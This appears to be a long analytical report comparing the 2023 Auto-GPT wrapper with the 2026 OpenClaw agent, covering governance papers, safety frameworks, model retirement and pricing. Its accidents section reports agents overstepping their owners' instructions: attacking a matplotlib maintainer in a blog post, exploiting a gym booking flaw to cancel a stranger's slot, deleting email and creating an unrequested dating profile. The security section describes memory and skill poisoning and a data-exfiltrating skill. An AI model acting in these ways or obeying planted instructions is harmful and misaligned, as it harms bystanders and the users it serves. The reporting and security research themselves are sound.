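50 steps:     50 × $0.055  =  $2.75    (GPT-4: $7.50)
```

OpenAI cut the cost of leaving agents to run by almost two-thirds, which suggests it was not worried about people doing so. This is only weak evidence, because the lower price applied to all customers.

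Altman was more cautious about OpenAI's own products. When a reporter at the conference asked which actions the company was comfortable letting GPT-4 take on the internet, he said that clear, direct actions were acceptable but anything involving high-level planning was not, according to Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*. In one demonstration that day, ChatGPT checked a calendar for conflicts and messaged a colleague about one, both at a person's request.

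Altman's limit did not apply to OpenAI's API customers. A hobbyist could still give GPT-4 a vague goal and have it write a plan and carry it out unattended. OpenAI's caution in November 2023 therefore limited what ChatGPT did, but wrapper developers and their users decided how much planning the same model did elsewhere.

### Duties for developer, deployer and user

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how to divide responsibility for agents. It defines agentic systems by how well they can pursue complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. The paper names three main parties, and one person or company can fill more than one of these roles.

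| Party | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | Give it safe default behaviour, and test what it can do |
| System deployer | Builds and operates the system around the model | Limit its actions, ask for approval of important ones, show what it is doing and monitor it |
| User | Starts the agent and sets its goal | Judge whether it suits the task, and supervise it as far as the task requires |

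Some duties fall on more than one party. For example, somebody should always be able to switch the agent off, and harmful actions should be traceable to a person or company. The paper argues that at least one human or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm an agent causes. It offers these practices as a starting point for discussion and lists unanswered questions about each. One is how an agent can ask for approval often enough to catch mistakes without leading people to approve everything out of habit.

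Auto-GPT already had several of the recommended features. It asked for approval, displayed the model's "thoughts" and stopped when the user pressed Ctrl+C. OpenAI could trace its calls to a paying customer, though someone who received a tweet or email from an agent could not. But the program does not fit the paper's roles well. Richards built the system but did not operate other people's copies, so each user was also partly the deployer. Many of these users had little idea how the code worked, yet they were largely responsible for limiting and monitoring it. AgentGPT fits better because its makers both built the system and ran it on their own website.

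The paper offered advice, and OpenAI's binding rules developed differently. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as housing, employment, credit and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* applies a similar rule to users of the company's ChatGPT agent. These rules require a person to be involved in certain decisions but do not prohibit a program from running by itself.

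### Testing models with wrappers attached

If outsiders can make a model more capable by adding a wrapper, a developer that tests the model alone will underestimate what people can do with it. ARC's loop was an early attempt to address this. Companies later added the idea to their safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities to test for and what precautions to take if a model has them.

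Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective training computation, and every three months, because a model can become more dangerous after training as people find better ways to fine-tune it and give it tools. The October 2024 revision was more explicit, requiring Anthropic's testers to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from wrappers, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

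OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which made "model autonomy" one of four risk categories. OpenAI committed to testing models with well-designed prompts, and to testing versions fine-tuned for the risk being tested. The revised framework of April 2025 called for tests with the best available wrappers.

These commitments have a practical weakness because a company can test a model only with the wrappers that exist at the time. A developer that had tested Opus 4.5 only in CORE-Agent, for instance, would have badly underestimated its abilities. Repeating the tests every few months and leaving a safety margin both reduce the problem, but testers still cannot anticipate what thousands of outsiders might invent.

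### What the hobbyists changed

Because these measures all followed Auto-GPT, it is tempting to treat them as responses to it. The dates support this only in part.

OpenAI was working on t** **ool use before the hobbyists were. It had trained WebGPT to use a browser years earlier, and its plugin announcement had already promised developers similar features for their own applications. Function calling most likely came from that promise, and would probably have arrived in 2023 without Auto-GPT. Testing with wrappers would probably also have happened without it, because ARC ran its loop before GPT-4's release. In that case, the testers partly influenced the hobbyists.

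The hobbyists are more likely to have influenced the Assistants API and the paper on governance, which came seven or eight months after Auto-GPT. By then, OpenAI had seen hundreds of thousands of people try agents and knew which parts developers repeatedly had to write themselves. This very likely had some effect on its plans. But other companies were also raising large sums to build agents, and OpenAI had discussed models that make and carry out long-term plans in its system card before either hobby program existed. The hobbyists probably made the demand for agents more obvious and the questions of responsibility more urgent, without originating either.

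OpenAI eventually sold its own version of the agent loop. By October 2026, its Agents API was in public testing, and developers could use it to change an agent's tools in the middle of a session. In 2023, people had needed Auto-GPT or a similar program to run an agent on OpenAI's models.

### The retirement of GPT-4

OpenAI never used its control over access to shut down the hobbyists' programs in 2023, but its routine retirement of old models later stopped unmodified copies from working. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, almost exactly three years after Richards put Auto-GPT on GitHub. The June 2023 version, which introduced function calling, lasted until 23 October 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4 from the API.

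By default, Auto-GPT used two models, named "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo". OpenAI had scheduled both names for shutdown on the same day in October, after which an unchanged copy of the program could no longer get a reply from either. OpenAI could cut off these copies without finding them or identifying their users. Richards's licence covered only his own code, not access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI said it was retiring the two models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and there is no sign that it wanted to stop old agents. It gave six months' notice and named a substitute for each model. GPT-4's substitute was GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model.

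A user could therefore revive an old wrapper by changing the model's name in its settings and perhaps updating some code. Because software written for one model may work differently with another, OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models' answers, speed and cost on typical requests. A user could also switch to another company's model or a free one. The shutdown cut off the model the old loop used, but anyone willing to make these changes could use a better one.

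The loss is harder to repair for customers who had fine-tuned GPT-4 than for those who had only written prompts. They lost their fine-tuned versions along with the original, and would have to repeat the work on another model. OpenAI is also restricting that option. It has already stopped new customers from fine-tuning models through its self-service system, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to start new training there.

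Anyone can still download the Auto-GPT of April 2023, but no one can run it on that month's GPT-4 through the ordinary API. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using a retired model if they pay for dedicated computing capacity. Without such an arrangement, outside researchers have to rely on tests that people ran while the model was available to judge whether a better wrapper could have made the original agents work.

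## Whether hobbyist agents worked once the models were stronger

OpenClaw is the closest thing to a second run of the 2023 experiment. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025. The program let him send WhatsApp messages to an AI agent on his own computer, and by mid-February 2026 it had more GitHub stars than AutoGPT has gathered since 2023. Like Richards and Nakajima, Steinberger didn't work for a model developer and had written a wrapper for other companies' models, but the models he used were far stronger than GPT-4.

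### A weekend project with five names

Steinberger was a more experienced developer than the hobbyists of 2023, having spent 13 years building a company that sold document-handling software. On OpenClaw's blog he described the program as a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". He first released it as Warelay, then renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in January. "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. He changed it to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later, and the program continued to work with Claude.

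Ecosyste.ms counted 117,532 stars for OpenClaw on 30 January. By 15 February it had 196,000, and its code had received 10,000 changes from 600 contributors, according to Willison (2026). The count reached about 247,000 in early March and 373,000 in May. At one point OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours, according to United Nations University, while Auto-GPT gained about 35,000 in its best recorded three days. OpenClaw's growth also lasted longer. Auto-GPT added only about 61,000 stars in the year after its first 100,000, while OpenClaw added twice as many between March and May. Stars are as poor a measure of use as they were in 2023. AISLE, a security company, put the number of people running OpenClaw in the millions, but nobody outside the project can easily check that figure.

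Programmers also kept working on OpenClaw. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, and its release post credits 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project.

### What users had it do

Many early users installed OpenClaw on a Mac mini desktop computer, left it running day and night, and messaged it from their phones, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Mathew's *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* lists jobs that fans described, including managing email, dealing with insurers and checking in for flights. Small businesses and freelancers used it to research potential customers.

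Steinberger told Fortune (2026) that he kept going because agents solved problems he had not programmed them to solve. One agent transcribed voice messages, and another checked on him after surgery.

Fans' stories also made Auto-GPT look good in its first weeks, so accounts from people who kept using an agent are more valuable. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* is by an analyst who relied on OpenClaw every day for coding, reviewing documents, reorganising files and writing summaries. The Tom's Hardware reporter who tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI in 2023 found no such use for either.

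Another example is Kip, an OpenClaw agent that Ben Welsh runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. *The Clawtributor* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes a fix to OpenClaw's control panel, where long names ran into the next column. A screenshot led to a bug report and then to a few lines of code with tests, which the project's maintainers accepted. Four more proposed changes were still waiting for review. The fix was small, and the post doesn't make clear how much Welsh helped, but the maintainers had a reason to reject bad code, a check that Auto-GPT's output rarely faced.

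The strongest evidence of heavy use is that Anthropic changed its billing in April 2026 because programs like OpenClaw consumed so much computing capacity. This does not prove that the work was good, since an agent stuck in a loop also consumes capacity, but people would eventually stop paying for a stuck agent. Overall, hobbyist agents did work for many everyday jobs in 2026, though nobody seems to have published the share of ordinary requests that OpenClaw completes.

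### Auto-GPT and OpenClaw side by side

| | Auto-GPT, April 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | The user types up to five goals in a terminal | A chat message, a timer or a signal from other software |
| Loop | One command per reply, until the model declares the goals complete or the user quits | Tool use until the model has a final reply, with a default limit of 48 hours |
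| Memory | A store of text that the program wiped at each start by default | Text files with a search index, which last between runs |
| Tools | 19 commands, plus plugins | Shell commands, files, a browser, messaging and more, plus "skills" that anyone can publish |
| Permission | The user approves each command by default | The agent runs commands without asking by default |
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Models from many companies, or one on the user's computer |
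| Cost | OpenAI charged for every call | A flat monthly subscription for many users until April 2026, otherwise a charge per call |

The loop changed least. OpenClaw's documentation describes a cycle in which the program gathers context, calls the model, runs the tools it requests and saves the result. Steinberger took the core of this loop from pi, an agent by another programmer, Mario Zechner. *The Agent Loop and Skills* argues that other parts were harder to build, including handling messages from many different apps, keeping a memory that outlasts the context window, and letting people who are not engineers write skills. A skill combines instructions for a kind of task with any tools the task needs.

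OpenClaw can also start work without a new message. Mazouchi describes a "heartbeat", a timer that periodically wakes the agent to check its task list. *OpenClaw Architecture* gives the example of an assistant making a phone call at three in the morning. A timer creates an event, the program puts it in a queue, the model takes a turn and a tool places the call. Such behaviour depends on a scheduling feature that a wrapper author wrote and a user left on, though it can look like the model's own initiative.

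The documentation also describes a check for stuck sessions, which looks for runs that have stopped producing replies, tool calls or other signs of activity. This check would not have caught Auto-GPT's weather run, because the model kept sending commands while it failed to subtract 9 from 12. If OpenClaw's users ran into fewer loops of that kind, better models are a likelier reason than this check.

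Steinberger's OpenClaw requires less approval from the user than Auto-GPT did. By default, it runs shell commands without asking for approval, and according to a later version of the project's README, tools run directly on the user's computer unless the user sets up a sandbox. OpenClaw does ask the user before it accepts direct messages from an unknown sender. This stops strangers from giving the agent orders, but it does not stop the agent from making a mistake or following orders hidden in an email.

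The new default makes sense for a program that people message from a phone, since approving every command would be tiresome. It was tolerable only because the models made fewer mistakes. An agent like this left running overnight on GPT-4 would rarely have produced useful work.

### The change in the models

METR measures an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

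OpenClaw became famous in January 2026, halfway between those dates. If the horizon grew at a steady percentage rate, its value at the halfway point was the geometric mean of the two figures:

```
√(1 hour × 27 hours)  =  about 5 hours
```

This is only a rough guide, because the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks. METR's tasks are also mostly software jobs with answers it can check, unlike a negotiation with an insurer. Still, checking in for a flight takes a person a few minutes. A model that could do half of five-hour programming tasks had much more ability than such errands require, whereas GPT-4 had failed many tasks that take a person a few minutes.

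A 50% success rate would be far too low for an assistant with access to somebody's email. Users could get much better odds by choosing short jobs or checking the results.

### Accidents and security flaws

ChaosGPT had failed at nearly everything it tried, but several incidents with OpenClaw happened because the agent was competent enough to carry out a bad idea.

In February 2026 an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Willison saw this as a sign of considerable autonomy, though the owner's instructions may have encouraged the agent to fight rejections.

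Willison also recorded a case from August in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found a security hole in an Australian gym's booking website, which did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tried this on a stranger at the top of a waiting list. The cancellation went through and moved the agent's user from fourth place to third, though the harm was trivial.

Other agents harmed or embarrassed their owners. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a Business Insider report about an alignment director at Meta, who described running to her Mac mini during an "email-deletion nightmare" with OpenClaw. A computer science student found that his agent had made him a profile on a dating site for agents and was screening matches. He had told it to explore such platforms, but not to find him a date.

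Security researchers found so many weaknesses that the counts need some care:

| Count | Source |
|---|---|
| 73 vulnerabilities disclosed by mid-February 2026, 15 of them found by AISLE | AISLE |
| 470 security advisories in one classification | *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* |
| 109 reports labelled critical, of which the project published 14 and closed 95 as invalid | OpenClaw |
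| 24 vulnerabilities confirmed in an outside audit: 2 high, 16 medium, 6 low | ClawBeat |

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces the advisories to recurring design flaws. For example, the program could be wrong about who had sent a message, and it misread commands when deciding whether to allow them. The maintainers replied on OpenClaw's blog that many alarming reports only described the program doing its job, such as a complaint that the agent runs commands. They have an interest in a low count, but they are right that such a report does not identify a bug. It does identify a risk, though, and a count of bugs leaves out everything that goes wrong when the code works as intended but the model makes a poor decision.

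The OpenClaw audit is better evidence about the code itself. Trail of Bits, a security firm, did it under an OpenAI programme, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the project fixed everything that needed action. One lesson was that an agent could keep using access its user had withdrawn, so the program has to recheck permissions during a long run. Auto-GPT's runs were seldom long or useful enough for that problem to matter.

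A stronger model does not remove these dangers. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried 12 kinds of attack on a working copy of OpenClaw, using two models from Anthropic and one each from Google and OpenAI. The attacks planted harmful material in what the agent keeps between runs, including its skills, its memory and its record of who it serves. They concluded that the vulnerabilities came from the architecture. Auto-GPT's poor memory made it a bad assistant, but it also meant that a planted instruction would usually disappear before the next run.

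Attackers can also get in through skills. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill on ClawHub, the project's sharing site, and that an agent can add skills to itself. Cisco's researchers tested one outside skill and found that it secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a test that found significant weaknesses in OpenClaw and five related programs, including KimiClaw and QClaw. In March 2026 China restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

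One maintainer had warned that the project was far too dangerous for people who could not use a command line. Version 2.0 made it much easier for those people to install but still left the sandbox off by default.

### Anthropic changed the price and OpenAI hired the author

An early README on OpenClaw's project page strongly recommended Claude Opus 4.5 with a $100 or $200 monthly Claude subscription. This was a very good deal for users, because Anthropic had designed its subscriptions for people who type a question and read the answer, whereas an agent can call the model all day (The Next Web, 2026).

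On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' allowance with OpenClaw, and it planned to extend the rule to all outside wrappers within weeks. Users could keep Claude if they paid for the extra use. According to Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole*, jobs that had fitted into a plan of $20 to $200 a month could now cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The Forrester analyst's agent would have cost $25 to $50 a day:

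```
30 × $25  =  $750 a month
30 × $50  =  $1,500 a month     (top subscription: $200)
```

The analyst found this unacceptable. For comparison, $50 would have run a busy Auto-GPT for less than three hours in 2023.

In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic was bringing outside agents back into its paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit. Anthropic gave capacity as its reason, and a user who paid the higher price could run the same agent with the same permissions, so none of this was an attempt to stop agents from acting unsupervised. Competition may have played a part, since Steinberger had joined Anthropic's main rival seven weeks before the April change, but the rule covered other wrappers too.

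OpenAI had left the hobbyists of 2023 alone, but this time it recruited a hobbyist, Steinberger. He told Fortune that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the server and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also approached him. On his blog, steipete, he wrote that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would require access to the newest models and research and more thought about safety. OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation, and *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would continue to support it. In late March, Heath (2026) found Steinberger having lunch with the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

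In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) saw the start of a familiar process in which large companies absorb open technology, and noted that OpenAI began as a non-profit. His worry is reasonable, since OpenAI now employs OpenClaw's founder and sponsors the project. But OpenClaw has the same permissive licence as Auto-GPT, so OpenAI cannot take back the copies people already have. GitHub and Nvidia also sponsor the project, which, in statements in it-daily's *Largest update to date*, rejects any business model that would tie users to one company or model.

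Companies also competed with OpenClaw. Neurohive's *OpenClaw* contrasts it with OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and Anthropic added a remote-control feature to Claude Code that February. In China, Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw. Microsoft's chief executive compared it to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) observes that commercial agents often imitate open-source projects such as OpenClaw or build on their code. By August, Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* called its functions ubiquitous and asked whether people still needed it.

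### How quickly users could change models

A user who lost the Claude subscription on 4 April could switch to another model the same day. The 30 January release had already added support for Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Chinese programmers had also adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models. Switching meant adding an account or key and editing a setting, and a plugin could choose a different model for each run. Because the agent's memory and skills were ordinary files on the user's computer, the new model could continue Claude's work. In 2023, by contrast, the open model Vicuna had not worked with Auto-GPT.

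Being able to switch models easily did not guarantee equally good results. Steinberger had recommended Opus 4.5 for its handling of long contexts and its better resistance to prompt injection, so a user who switched to another model to save money might have got a less safe agent. Months later, one commentator thought that no open model had yet matched Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. A later README on OpenClaw's project page no longer names a favourite and instead recommends a current flagship model from a company the user trusts. This suggests either that several models had become good enough or that the project no longer wanted to send its users to Anthropic.

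In October 2026, a tester ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a small Qwen model. The agent used no outside company's computers, so no model developer could have cut it off. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. The sandbox was off, so a stronger model could have reached those files too. The test shows little about how useful such a small model is.

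Nobody has published how many users left Claude in April or how satisfied they were afterwards. OpenAI evidently expected some to switch, since Axios described it trying to recruit them to Codex. Users who did so became subject to OpenAI's terms instead of Anthropic's.

### What the comparison supports

OpenClaw supports the claim that one wrapper author can start agents on a huge scale without permission. Steinberger decided that commands would run without approval, and hundreds of thousands of people starred the project before any company or government had much to say about it. His choices affected safety as well as popularity, because the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested exploited his design with models from three companies. But he still depended on the model developers. His program became useful once good models existed, and he cited access to better ones as a reason for joining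 OpenAI.

**Model developers.** The evidence supports the argument from training. The basic loop of 2026 resembled that of 2023, but developers had made the models far better, and the results improved enormously. The argument from access has less support, though it was not fully tested. Anthropic made one way of paying more expensive, which disrupted many users but left them several alternatives. No developer tried to refuse OpenClaw's calls altogether, and nobody knows what would have happened if the leading companies had done so together.

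Mowshowitz hoped that the early spread of weak agents would teach people to handle later ones. It did not teach them to be more careful with permissions, since the most popular hobbyist agent of 2026 had a riskier default than that of 2023. He had also predicted that prompt injection would be a major problem, and Steinberger acknowledged in January that it was still unsolved. However, most of the recorded accidents were small, and strangers found and fixed hundreds of flaws in public. That learning came from OpenClaw, and it is not clear that Auto-GPT contributed to it.

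The timing can also support either side of the overhang argument. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by the end of January a hobbyist's agent had become widely popular. Mowshowitz could argue that constant tinkering kept the gap to a short two months. A critic could point to how suddenly so many people gave capable agents access to their computers.

None of this shows how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it. OpenClaw had better models than Auto-GPT, but also a lasting memory, a more convenient way to give orders and hundreds of contributors. Part of the improvement also came from users asking for easier things, such as "check me in for my flight" instead of "increase my net worth". By then, flat subscriptions also let people experiment for hours without watching a bill.

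METR found that Opus 4.5 did as well in a very simple loop as in Claude Code, which suggests that the model contributed most. Testing this for hobbyist agents would require running the April 2023 version of Auto-GPT on a current model, with only the changes needed to connect it, and giving it the jobs that OpenClaw's users give their agents. The opposite experiment, running OpenClaw on GPT-4, is no longer possible through the ordinary API because GPT-4 has been retired.
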